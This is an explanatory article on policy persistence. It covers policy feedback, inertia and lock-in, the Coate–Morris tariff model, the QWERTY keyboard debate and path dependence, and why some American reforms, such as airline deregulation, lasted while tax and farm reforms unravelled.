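# Policy persistence: how early policies create the conditions for their own continuation

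## What it means for a policy to persist

Policy persistence is the tendency of a policy, or of the social change it started, to continue after the people and conditions that produced it have gone. Economists and political scientists study it because many public goals take far longer to reach than any government lasts. Ending greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example, because power stations and steelworks run for decades while most elected governments face voters every four or five years. The next parliament can also amend or repeal any ordinary law the current one passes.

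In a 2013 report for the research organisation RAND, Steven Isley, Robert Lempert and two colleagues described climate policymakers as having a brief window in which to act, after which the policy develops in ways they no longer control. The results they hope to see in thirty years depend on the decisions of people who have not yet taken office. They therefore need to find a first policy that will give those people their own reasons to continue it.

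Patashnik and Weaver (2020) observed in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that analysts who consider politics at all usually ask only whether a proposal can win enough votes to pass. But the political struggle over major reforms continues after they become law, as Patashnik (2008) argued in *Reforms at Risk*.

### Text, strictness and direction

When people say a policy lasted, they may mean that its legal text is still in force, that it is still as strict as it was, or that society is still moving in the direction it set. A policy can last in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a country passes a Carbon Charge Act that makes every factory pay 30 dollars for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits.

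In one possible future, nobody repeals the Act. Successive governments leave the charge at 30 dollars while other prices double, and they exempt steel and later cement. After twenty years the Act is still law, but the charge is worth half what it was, and the largest emitters do not pay it and burn as much coal as ever.

In another version, a new government repeals the Act in its sixth year and replaces it with a market in emission permits, where the price settles at about 30 dollars. The original text is no longer law, but a factory owner notices little difference because the new policy is just as strict.

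Suppose instead that a government hostile to the charge repeals it and puts nothing in its place. By then, most steelmakers have bought electric furnaces, the makers of those furnaces have learned to build them cheaply, and few young engineers know the old process. As the last coal furnaces wear out, their owners replace them with electric ones to save money. Emissions keep falling with no carbon law, so the policy's direction has persisted without its text or its strictness. The opposite can also happen. The Act and the charge can stay in place for decades while factories add the cost to their prices and nothing else changes.

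The RAND report similarly distinguishes a policy's strictness from its architecture, meaning the rest of its design, such as who has to pay a carbon tax and who receives the money. The report assumes that the architecture survives later changes of government, while new legislators raise or lower the price of carbon. It also describes two futures that begin with the same kind of small carbon tax. In both, some firms invest in cleaner equipment and lobby for a higher tax, while others lobby to keep it low. The tax rises enough to transform the industry in one future, but only slightly in the other, where high emissions continue indefinitely. Neither future involves a repeal, so a measure based only on repeals would count both as successes.

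### How a policy changes its own politics

Once in force, a policy can change the politics that decide its future, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. The policy changes what things cost, and people and firms respond by investing, moving, training or buying equipment. Those responses change which technologies are cheap and which groups are large, rich or organised. The groups then press the government for policies that suit their new situation, which influences its next decision. That decision changes costs again, and the process repeats.

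A theory of policy persistence has to explain how introducing the policy changed somebody's incentives. The economists Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, showed why it is not enough to say that interest groups defend the policies they benefit from. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they were presumably strong enough to obtain it in the first place. The subsidy would then exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it, so the earlier decision would not be the reason it survived.

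They attribute persistence to investment that people cannot get back. Their small model has one firm, two periods and two sectors in which the firm can operate. A government policy, such as a tariff on imports, makes one sector more profitable, and moving between sectors costs money. In the second period, a politician decides whether the tariff will apply, and the firm can offer him a contribution in return for it. The politician cares about the country's total wealth as well as his own income, so the contribution has to make up for the damage the tariff does.

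Some invented numbers show how the model works. The firm earns 10 in the export sector. In the sector that competes with imports, it earns 14 with the tariff and 6 without. Each move between sectors costs 2. The tariff costs the citizens 9 when the firm produces behind it. The politician values one unit of contributions as much as one unit of national wealth.

| Where the firm is when the politician decides | Firm's gain from the tariff | Country's loss from the tariff | Result |
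|---|---|---|---|
| Export sector | 2 (it would move and earn 14 − 2, instead of 10) | 7 | No tariff |
| Import-competing sector | 6 (it would earn 14, instead of moving back for 10 − 2) | 3 | Tariff |

A firm still in the export sector would have to pay 7 to gain 2, so it does not lobby. A firm that has already moved pays 3 to gain 6. Its gain is larger by 4, twice the cost of a move, because it no longer has to pay to enter the favoured sector and would have to pay to leave it. The damage the politician must weigh is smaller by the same amount. Whether the firm has moved depends on whether there was a tariff in the first period. With a tariff from the start, moving brings the firm 23 over the two periods, after the contribution, and staying brings 20. Without one, moving early in the hope of a later tariff would bring only 15. The first tariff therefore causes the second, although the country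 is poorer with the tariff in either case.

If moving costs nothing, the link between the periods disappears. Coate and Morris therefore made the testable prediction that policies should persist more where they have caused more sunk investment. They noted that the economist Dani Rodrik had made the related argument in 1991 that a reform is more likely to survive if private investment responds strongly to it.

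The result also depends on the assumption, which Coate and Morris call critical, that only the firm can lobby. Citizens don't lobby because the tariff costs each of them too little to be worth organising against. If they could organise, they would outbid the firm, and the wasteful tariff would lapse. The model therefore fits a subsidy that few people notice better than a carbon tax, where firms on both sides have money and lobbyists. The pressure to keep a policy doesn't have to come from lobbying. Coate and Morris pointed to economic growth models in which spending on schools changes what the next generation earns, and so how much schooling it votes for.

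### Feedback and inertia

Many laws stay in force simply because nobody gets round to repealing them. Legislatures have little time, and they must reach agreement to change a law but not to keep it. Coate and Morris found this advantage of the status quo in an earlier theory by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, in which groups put off a reform that would benefit them all because each is holding out for a better share of the gains. A policy can have this kind of inertia without having changed anyone's interests.

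We can distinguish feedback from inertia by imagining that the Carbon Charge Act would lapse at midnight unless parliament voted to renew it. If the Act has lasted through feedback, the furnace makers and the steelmakers who bought from them will lobby for renewal. If it has lasted through inertia, nobody will lobby for it and it will lapse. Inertia protects a law well enough against indifference, but gives little protection against a new majority that has promised to repeal it. It can still help a reformer, because firms may invest on the strength of a policy during the years when nobody attacks it.

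The test does not settle every case. A group that was powerful enough to win a policy may simply have stayed powerful, and it too would turn up at midnight. Coate and Morris raised this difficulty about the farmers. Feedback also does not always depend on investment. People often fight harder to keep a benefit than they would have fought to get it, even if they have invested nothing because of it. Coate and Morris were wary of this explanation, since it is hard to know in general what people regard as already theirs. Where it holds, it counts as feedback, because having the policy changed how hard people will fight.

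Self-reinforcing feedback makes a policy more likely to continue or grow stronger, while self-undermining feedback makes it more likely to be repealed or weakened. A 1988 American reform that added benefits to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, produced self-undermining feedback. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, older people objected to paying premiums at once for benefits they would receive only later, and their protests led to repeal. The reform had produced an organised group with a strong interest in ending it.

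### Constituencies and lock-in

A policy's constituency is the group that gains from it and will act politically to keep it. A policy can do a lot of good and still have almost no constituency, because the people who gain may not act. Everyone who breathes cleaner air gains from the Carbon Charge Act, but few of them will write to a minister about it. The furnace makers are far fewer, but they have more reason to act because their orders are at stake.

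Long-running feedback can end in lock-in, a state so hard to leave that it continues even when a better alternative exists. Lock-in is an extreme case of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events. The World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* lists several causes, including money already spent on long-lived equipment, skill built up with the established technology, and self-fulfilling expectations, as when people invest in the old system because everybody expects it to last.

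Lock-in usually involves a whole system rather than a single machine. The petrol car depends on filling stations, mechanics, oil refineries, suburbs, insurance rules and the habit of driving to work, and each of these depends on the car. Scholars call this a socio-technical system, meaning technologies together with the firms, users, rules and habits that have grown up around them. Bernstein and Hoffmann (2016) explained the world's dependence on carbon in this way. Energy, transport and the wider economy reinforce one another, from the local level to the global, which makes it hard to change any one of them alone.

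A climate policy thus has to break one lock-in, and its supporters often hope to create another. Delay makes the first task harder. *Carbon Lock-in Through Capital Stock Inertia Associated with Weak Near-term Climate Policies* (2015) used ten models of energy and the economy to compare policies for the following two decades. It projected that with weak targets for 2030, excess carbon dioxide emissions in that year, mainly from coal-fired electricity, would come to nearly half of the world's emissions in 2010. The reasoning is that a coal plant built under a weak policy is still there, along with its owners, when a stricter one arrives.

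### When persistence does harm

Persistence is not good in itself. The tariff in the model persists and leaves the country poorer. Coate and Morris cited real policies that continued after the original reasons for them had gone: American farm programmes that began as a way to help poor farmers and continued after the recipients were much richer than the taxpayers who paid for them, and tariffs in developing countries that protected local industry long after economists had discredited the strategy behind them.

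Coate and Morris also found that persistence can deter politicians from introducing policies that would do good for a few years and harm after that. A politician who knows that such a policy will be hard to remove may refuse to introduce it, and everyone loses the short-term gain. Coate and Morris call this political failure, although the politician in their account is right that the policy would have stayed.

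The difficulty grows when nobody can say in advance which policies will deserve to last. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses the term deep uncertainty for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely future events are. They often do not know how later governments will behave. In 2007, when the United States Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government bodies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Analysts at RAND varied that payment from nothing to full compensation, along with sixteen other uncertain quantities, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. This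 method of running a model under very many combinations of assumptions to see when a policy succeeds or fails is called exploratory modelling. A model of carbon pricing published in 2015 applied it to policy persistence.

One response to deep uncertainty is an adaptive policy, which states in advance what officials will monitor and which findings will lead them to change it. Lempert and colleagues describe a test of the idea on the long-range plan of a Californian water agency. The fixed plan exceeded its cost limit in nearly 120 of 200 possible futures. With a check every five years, and corrective action whenever the gap between supply and demand grew too wide, the same plan exceeded the limit in about 30. How much of that gain would carry over to national legislation is uncertain, because a parliament, unlike a water agency, has to leave the updates to its successors. It is also uncertain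 whether a first policy should be hard to undo at all, a dispute that has since reached the rules for advanced artificial intelligence.

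## The first theories of self-reinforcing choices, 1985 to 2000

The modern theory of how early choices sustain themselves began with the study of technology rather than laws. In the 1980s two economists, Paul David and W. Brian Arthur, studied markets with increasing returns, in which a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one. Other economists were slow to take an interest. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four top journals rejected Arthur's first paper on the subject over six years because increasing returns seemed too rare and esoteric to quite count as economics.

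### The typewriter keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still begins with QWERTY when nothing about a computer requires it. Early typewriters printed with metal bars that jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession. Their inventor, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes, rearranged the letters by trial and error until the bars clashed less often. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout.

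QWERTY had little hold on the market at first. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival inventors were building typewriters with no bars that could jam. Some of these used the Ideal keyboard, whose main row had ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

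David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which people learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices needed machines that matched the training of the typists they could hire, and typists needed training that matched the machines in offices, so each additional QWERTY machine or typist gave others more reason to choose QWERTY. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

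### Early draws from an urn

David compared the typists' decisions to draws from an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The simplest version starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

Before the first draw, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected final share of red rises to 2/3. The expected share after the second draw is also 2/3, because that draw has a 2/3 chance of raising red's share to 3/4 and a 1/3 chance of lowering it to 1/2.

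Suppose the urn already holds 50 red balls and 50 blue. A red draw leaves 51 red balls out of 101, which moves the expected final share of red by about half a percentage point, compared with nearly 17 points for the first draw from the small urn.

Neither colour has to win in this version. Starting from one ball of each, red's share is as likely to settle near 10 per cent as near 50 or 90. One keyboard took over almost completely, which requires stronger feedback. Feedback would be stronger if two red balls against one blue gave red a 4/5 chance of the next draw instead of 2/3, and if red's advantage went on growing faster than its lead. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues that in generalised urns with such unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share is certain to approach 100 per cent, but nobody can know beforehand which colour. If policy feedback is of the weaker kind,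 a first law might influence later policy without determining it.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) described buyers with different tastes choosing between technologies that improve as more people use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and that getting the one they prefer is worth an extra 3 to them. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value for the next. The buyers arrive in random order, and at first they all choose the one they prefer. But once A is four buyers ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, so everybody buys A from then on. On average, it takes only 16 buyers for one technology to gain a lead of four.

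Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that the winner may be the less efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it. In the invented example, a subsidy of 2 brings back B's natural buyers when A is four buyers ahead, but if the government waits until A is 100 ahead, it has to offer more than 97. Buyers can make the lock-in worse by picking A just because they expect other buyers to make it the winner.

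None of this happens with diminishing returns, where each buyer makes a technology less attractive to the next, so a lead tends to shrink again. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows mathematically that, in this case, the time the market spends in each position over the long run does not depend on where it started.

### Did the market choose the wrong keyboard?

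David also claimed that the market had settled on the wrong system. He relied on experiments from the 1940s in which the US Navy retrained typists on a keyboard designed by August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington. The typists supposedly became so much faster that the gain covered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose by 75 per cent, from 32 words a minute to 56. The speed of 18 typists retrained on QWERTY rose by only 28 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy's report, and eventually traced a copy to Dvorak International. They told the story to a general audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996).

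The Navy had measured the two groups differently, however. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last. For the QWERTY typists, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some of their early progress as part of the starting point. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. How the Navy chose that group is also unclear. Earle Strong, who later tested keyboards for the federal government, reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the Navy experiment himself. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, the government's later test found QWERTY at least as efficient.

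Liebowitz and Margolis objected to the theory as well as the history. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they pointed out that path dependence often does no harm. A man who parts his hair on the left all his life because of a childhood whim loses nothing by it. Sometimes people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew, such as buying a machine a year before somebody invents a better one. They argued that path dependence counts against markets only when people could have avoided the mistake, and that such mistakes are rare because somebody usually stands to profit from preventing them.

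Liebowitz and Margolis tested their argument on an example of Arthur's. The first person to adopt technology A gets 10 from it and would get only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is better for everyone if more than thirty people eventually adopt. Arthur expected people to choose A and stay with it. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who know how B will improve, and that many others will adopt, have good reason to choose B. If nobody knows, choosing A was not an avoidable mistake. If only a few know, they can acquire the rights to B, offer it cheaply at first and recover the money from later customers. In a version with two towns competing for firms, they calculated that a landowner in the better town could afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract the first firms, while his rival could afford only 1,450.

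Their real-world example was the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 the electronics company RCA began selling VHS machines, which could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony lost its early lead because buyers cared more about recording time than about Sony's smaller cassette.

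Later research has weakened David's example, though it still has some value. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in with laboratory experiments in 2009 and found no case where people stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a laboratory cannot easily recreate years of training. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, concluded from probability calculations and simple search experiments that the evidence strongly supports David's arguments. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient answers to the needs and technical problems of their time. These findings are compatible if the layout suited the first machines and people kept it after the original reason had gone. But the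 dispute continues, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for fixing two misconceptions in many people's minds.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they deny that anyone has shown a market to be stuck with an avoidable mistake. The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that markets choose badly, but it still illustrates how training and equipment can hold a choice in place. A government that hopes its first policy will steer later ones only needs early choices to persist in this way.

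### From markets to politics

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied these ideas to government. Pierson (1992) noted that scholars had traditionally treated policies as outcomes to explain, and had only recently taken an interest in their political consequences. In 1993 he divided policy feedback into resource effects and interpretive effects.

A resource effect changes what people have, and so what they want from politics and how well they can fight for it. In Sweden, for example, the state has long subsidised unemployment insurance funds with close ties to the trade unions. This gave workers an extra reason to join a union, and gave the unions more members and money to defend the arrangement. Coate and Morris mention a related argument that policies can make it easier to organise. A subsidy for a particular region draws people there and helps them identify who else benefits, so they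 can form a lobby more easily. They also cite a model in which a government's technology policy influences the skills that workers learn. Those skills then determine whether the workers gain or lose from the next technology, and so what policy they support.

An interpretive effect changes what people believe, including what they think the government owes them. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted American workers to help pay for their Social Security pensions through a tax on their wages. He expected them to feel they had earned the pensions, and he thought this would stop later politicians from abolishing them. Pensions of the same size funded from general taxation would have given workers the same income but a weaker claim to it. Even a generous subsidy may therefore do little for its own survival if people never notice that they receive it.

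In 2000 Pierson argued that increasing returns should be even more common in politics than in markets. Liebowitz and Margolis's defence of markets relies on owners who profit by correcting a mistake and on competitors who win over dissatisfied customers. No owner stands to profit from fixing a pension system, and a voter who dislikes it cannot easily take her contributions elsewhere. It is often hard to tell whether a policy has worked, and politicians facing an election have little reason to accept costs now for benefits in twenty years. People who win power can also use it to rewrite the rules in their favour.

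This gives reasons to expect lock-in in politics but does not show how often it happens. The urn analogy is also imperfect, because drawing a red ball never leads anyone to add blue ones, while a new law often provokes its opponents to organise. For example, older Americans organised against the 1988 Medicare reform and got it repealed.

### Easier to keep than to adopt

Coate and Morris used a tariff model, circulated in 1995 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999, to work out when feedback is strong enough to decide whether a policy survives. Neither the urn nor Pierson's two effects specify those conditions. The model centres on the difference between what it takes to adopt a policy and what it takes to keep one.

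A simpler case with invented numbers shows the gap. A proposed policy would cost the rest of society 8. It would be worth 10 to a firm that already has the right equipment, but the equipment costs 4 and has no other use, so the policy is worth 6 to a firm that has not yet bought it. A government that compares gains and losses will refuse the policy, because 6 is less than 8.

Suppose a government passes the policy anyway, as a favour to the firm, and the firm buys the equipment. A new government then takes office and reconsiders the policy before it has had any other effect.

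| When the government decides | Value to the firm | Cost to everyone else | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the firm has adapted | 6 | 8 | Refuse |
| After the firm has spent 4 on adapting | 10 | 8 | Keep |

The new government is right to keep the policy, since the 4 spent on equipment is gone whatever it does. But equipment and policy together have cost society 12 for a gain of 10, a loss of 2. This assumes that the policy brings its gain and its cost only once. If both recurred every year, the surplus of 2 in each later year would eventually exceed the loss, and the government that refused the policy would have been short-sighted.

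A reform can also be easier to keep than to adopt even when nobody has invested in it. Coate and Morris contrast their theory with one by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, in which voters do not know in advance who will gain. Suppose a reform will give three of five voters 1 each and cost the other two 1 each. Two voters already know that they will gain. The other three know only that one of them will gain and two will lose, so each expects to lose on average, and the reform fails by three votes to two. If it takes effect anyway, the third winner learns that she gains, and the reform survives a later vote by three to two.

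### The conditions in Coate and Morris's model

In the tariff model, unlike in the equipment example, the policy still makes the country poorer after the firm has adapted. It survives because the firm pays a politician who cares about his own income as well as national wealth. The firm chooses its sector after learning the first period's policy, and chooses again after the politician decides the second period's policy.

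Let *g* be the extra profit the firm makes in the protected sector while the tariff is in force, and *s* the cost of one move between sectors. Let *D* be the country's loss from the tariff, leaving aside the cost of moving. Finally, let *γ* be the amount of national wealth the politician will sacrifice for one unit of income. The firm can obtain a tariff when its gain is greater than the contribution the politician requires:

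- for a new tariff, *g* − *s* > (*D* + *s*)/*γ*
- for an existing tariff, after the firm has moved, *g* + *s* > (*D* − *s*)/*γ*

The moving cost makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. In the earlier tariff example, *g* was 4, *s* was 2 and *D* was 5. The outcome then depends on the politician:

| Wealth he will sacrifice for one unit of income (*γ*) | New tariff | Existing tariff |
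|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Refused | Removed |
| Between 0.5 and 3.5 | Refused | Kept |
| More than 3.5 | Passed | Kept |

The first tariff makes a difference only in the middle row. A very honest politician removes the tariff however much the firm has invested, and a very greedy one passes it whether or not it existed before. Coate and Morris therefore say that having a politician with both motives is essential to their result. They also assume that his character does not depend on the first period, and concede that the tariff might not persist if voters reacted to it by electing somebody harder to buy.

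Their assumptions about lobbying are also demanding, beyond the assumption that citizens cannot organise. If several firms benefit and each decides separately how much to give, each may leave the others to pay, and the tariff can lapse even though the firms together would have paid enough to save it. The politician may also have a less wasteful way to favour the firm, such as a cash grant. If he will only burden citizens up to a limit, he may replace the tariff with the grant, which ends the policy even though the firm keeps its privilege.

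Coate and Morris assume that the firm correctly predicts how its location will affect the politician's later decision. The firm does not need this foresight to move in response to the tariff, because they also assume that the move pays for itself within one period.

A far-sighted firm creates a different problem, because in the equipment example it could spend the 4 before any policy existed and so make the policy worth adopting for the government. Coate and Morris limit this possibility by making it expensive to move early, since a firm in the favoured sector earns much less without the tariff. Where early investment is cheap, a firm's adaptation to a policy is weak evidence that the policy caused it.

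### Choosing the first policy

Coate and Morris attribute the political failure in their model, the refusal to introduce a policy that would do good only briefly, to a commitment problem. Before the second period begins, the incumbent faces an election against a challenger with the same preferences. The challenger cannot commit to removing the policy, because once the firm has moved he will accept its contribution.

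The incumbent's reluctance depends on the risk of losing office. In the cases Coate and Morris examine, an incumbent certain of re-election would go ahead, because he would collect the later contribution himself and it would compensate him for the harm. The summary of the 1999 article instead attributes the reluctance to voters, who withhold support from policies with temporary benefits because they expect the policies to persist.

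The same mechanism can make a temporary ban permanent. International lenders such as the World Bank often make loans on condition that a government changes its economic policies, and critics ask why the government would not change them back once it has the money. Coate and Morris imagine a firm in the favoured sector that can win its subsidy in both periods. A lender offers the country a loan on condition that there is no subsidy in the first period. If the loan is large enough, the firm cannot afford to outbid it and moves to the other sector. By the second period the condition has expired, but the firm would have to pay to move back, so the subsidy is no longer worth what the politician would charge for it.

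That outcome requires the firm to leave. A firm that could survive cheaply for a few years without the subsidy might stay and start lobbying again as soon as the condition expired.

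## Why some reforms lasted and others unravelled, 2003 to 2015

The firm in Coate and Morris's model kept its tariff because it had moved into the sector the tariff protected. Until the 2000s, political scientists had done little to find out whether firms behave this way after real reforms, partly because many of them thought government programmes hardly ever ended. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman had found that when the American government abolished an agency, it moved the agency's programmes to another part of the bureaucracy.

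In the article *After the Public Interest Prevails* (2003) and later in *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik studied reforms that benefit the public at large, often by taking privileges away from organised groups. Kelman (2008) pointed out in *How to sustain reforms* that these are among the hardest reforms to achieve, because no powerful interest groups support them and some often oppose them. They should also be hard to keep, because the public loses interest once the law has passed, while the groups that lost their privileges still want them back.

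### Investment and old alliances

Patashnik argues that a reform's survival depends partly on whether firms and other groups invest in the new arrangement, by spending money or reorganising on the assumption that it will stay. It also depends on whether the old coalitions break up, so that groups which used to lobby together no longer want the same thing.

Reforms have four possible outcomes, depending on how much groups invest in them and whether the old alliances survive. If groups invest little, legislators may reverse the reform, or erode it by making one exception after another until little of it is left. If groups invest heavily but the old alliances survive, the reform becomes entrenched, because even groups that liked the old rules now have too much to lose by going back. If groups invest heavily and the old alliances collapse, the reform reconfigures politics. Patashnik found the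 most lasting reforms in this last group, where no remaining coalition can restore the old policy.

Airline deregulation is Patashnik's clearest example of a reform that lasted. Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly between states and what fares they could charge, which protected the established airlines from competition. The Airline Deregulation Act gave those decisions to the airlines. It also abolished the Board, which closed at the end of 1984. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer count such a step among the most robust changes a reformer can make. After the Board closed, an airline that wanted protection from competition would have had to persuade Congress to create a new regulator.

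By then airlines had also built hub networks, in which passengers from many smaller cities change planes at one large airport, and new companies had entered the market that could not have existed under the old rules. Kelman also mentions the bankruptcies of old carriers, which removed some members of the group that had once defended regulation. Many of the others had spent heavily on networks that depended on choosing their own routes. Passengers gained from lower fares, but each had too little at stake to organise, and the airlines themselves became the constituency for deregulation. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, they asked Congress for money, and it gave them grants and loan guarantees without bringing back fare controls.

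The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was launched with more fanfare but fared worse. It cut the top rate of income tax from 50 per cent to 28 and recovered the revenue by removing deductions and tax shelters. Its supporters wanted people to invest in the best businesses rather than those with the largest tax breaks. But a tax code that favours no particular investment gives people little reason to make investments that depend on the code staying that way. No firm would lose a factory if Congress granted another firm an exception, but a firm could gain a great deal by obtaining one itself.

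Congress also kept its existing procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could return to the committees they had always lobbied. Patashnik and Zelizer note that it added no new budget rules or limits on campaign finance to protect the reform. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice-president when the Act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. Congress raised the top rate to 31 per cent in 1990 and 39.6 per cent in 1993, and the loopholes returned. The country's tax law is still officially the Internal Revenue Code of 1986, so the text has lasted much better than the policy of lower rates and fewer loopholes.

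The 1996 farm reform was undone faster. Since the 1930s the government had supported the prices of major crops, and in return it often restricted what farmers could plant. The Federal Agriculture Improvement and Reform Act, known as Freedom to Farm, removed most of these restrictions and replaced payments that rose when prices fell with fixed payments for seven years. Many supporters hoped these payments would be the last. Crop prices were high at the time, so farmers gave up little by agreeing.

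Prices then fell, and Congress voted emergency payments to farmers every year from 1998 to 2001. In 2002 it passed a law that restored payments linked to prices. *Creating Competitive Markets* (Landy and Levin 2016) therefore lists the attempt to end these subsidies among the market reforms that governments soon undid.

Farmers had taken the fixed payments without investing in anything that would make a new subsidy unwelcome. The farm lobby and the agriculture committees in Congress were still there, and peanut growers had kept their price support even in the 1996 Act. Congress had also suspended a 1949 farm law instead of repealing it, so the old price supports would return if Congress failed to pass a new farm bill when the 1996 Act expired. This gave farm groups a strong bargaining position. The freedom to choose crops did last, however. Farmers had invested in that part of the reform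 by changing what they planted.

### When investment is not enough

The three cases fit Patashnik's explanation well, but he chose reforms that differ greatly in other respects. A fall in crop prices hurts many farmers at the same time and makes it easy for politicians to sympathise with them, whereas a fare war hurts one airline and helps another. Other American reforms show more clearly what the two conditions leave out.

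Sometimes legislators win votes for a programme by spreading its benefits so thinly that no group cares enough to defend it. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was supposed to test whether intensive help could break the cycle of poverty in about a dozen distressed cities. To win enough votes, its supporters widened it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing the total budget. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, no group was enthusiastic about defending the result, and a few years later the government merged the programme into another source of funding.

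Reconstruction, the attempt to secure the rights of freed slaves after the American Civil War, is a harder case for the theory. African Americans invested heavily in the new order, winning elections and building dense local organisations. But white southerners used violence and new laws to stop them voting, and African Americans could not defend their position without federal support. The federal courts were unsympathetic to much of the project, and many people were uneasy about soldiers enforcing the law in peacetime. Reconstruction collapsed after the troops left. Its beneficiaries were committed and organised, but they lacked the strength that a constituency also needs to defeat a policy's opponents.

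### How a policy creates its opponents

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver objected that research on feedback had concentrated too much on policies that build support. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (2010), they argued that self-undermining feedback is probably very common. In 2015 they set out three ways it can work.

One kind of backlash begins when a policy imposes unexpected losses on people who are already organised. The Lacey Act in the United States is an example. Congress amended it, with the support of environmental groups and the timber industry's main association, so that the government could seize wood harvested or traded in breach of another country's laws. The authorities then acted against Gibson, a famous guitar maker, which caused a backlash, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to weaken the law. The unusually broad coalition that had supported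 the amendment had not prepared for this reaction.

Losses matter more once voters notice them, and people fight hard to keep what they have, so opponents of a policy can do well by drawing attention to its costs. The 1988 Medicare reform, for example, charged the richest older people up to 800 dollars extra, less than the new insurance was worth, and charged others less or nothing extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full 800 dollars. As Patashnik and Zelizer recount, support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. Anger at paying in advance was only part of the reason, since many who turned against the law would never have paid the charge they feared.

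Their third mechanism is the availability of alternatives. Voters may put up with an unpopular policy for years because nobody has a workable replacement. If one appears, through experience abroad or a rival programme at home, the same level of dissatisfaction can be enough to end the policy.

Social Security nearly lost out to a separate programme for the elderly poor. American workers began paying the payroll tax in 1937, but under the original law monthly pensions would not start until 1942, and the rival programme was already paying benefits and gaining supporters. Roosevelt had counted on workers feeling entitled to their pensions, but that feeling could do little for Social Security until it began paying them. In 1939 Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended them to the families of workers who had died. Further changes in 1950 made Social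 Security much stronger than its rival.

The repairs came from Congresses with Democratic majorities that wanted the programme to succeed. A government that expects to lose the next election cannot count on its successor to repair its programmes.

Self-undermining feedback does not always lead to change either. Jacobs and Weaver questioned the usual assumption that self-reinforcing feedback keeps policies stable and self-undermining feedback disrupts them. A pension programme whose supporters keep winning larger pensions is constantly changing. If taxpayers organise against each increase, their resistance may hold the programme at its present size without threatening to end it.

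### Feedback by design

Climate policy seems badly suited to building support. *Durable by Design?* (2020) describes it as especially vulnerable to weakening and reversal because it generally takes on powerful industries and gives voters no quick, visible benefit. But in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) hoped to use path dependence deliberately. It had helped entrench fossil fuels, and they thought it could in principle do the same for clean energy.

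"Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems" (2012) calls climate change "super wicked" because time is running out, the people trying to solve it also cause it, no central authority controls all the necessary decisions, and governments keep putting off the costs even though they know the danger. Governments in this position resemble a smoker who pays somebody on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday because she knows she will want to smoke by then.

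Levin and colleagues suggest that policymakers ask three things about any proposal: what would make it hard to reverse from the start, what would strengthen the support of the people it first affects, and what would bring in more people over time. They consider the second and third essential. Making a policy hard to reverse at the start helps because it gives support time to grow, but a policy can last without this if support grows quickly.

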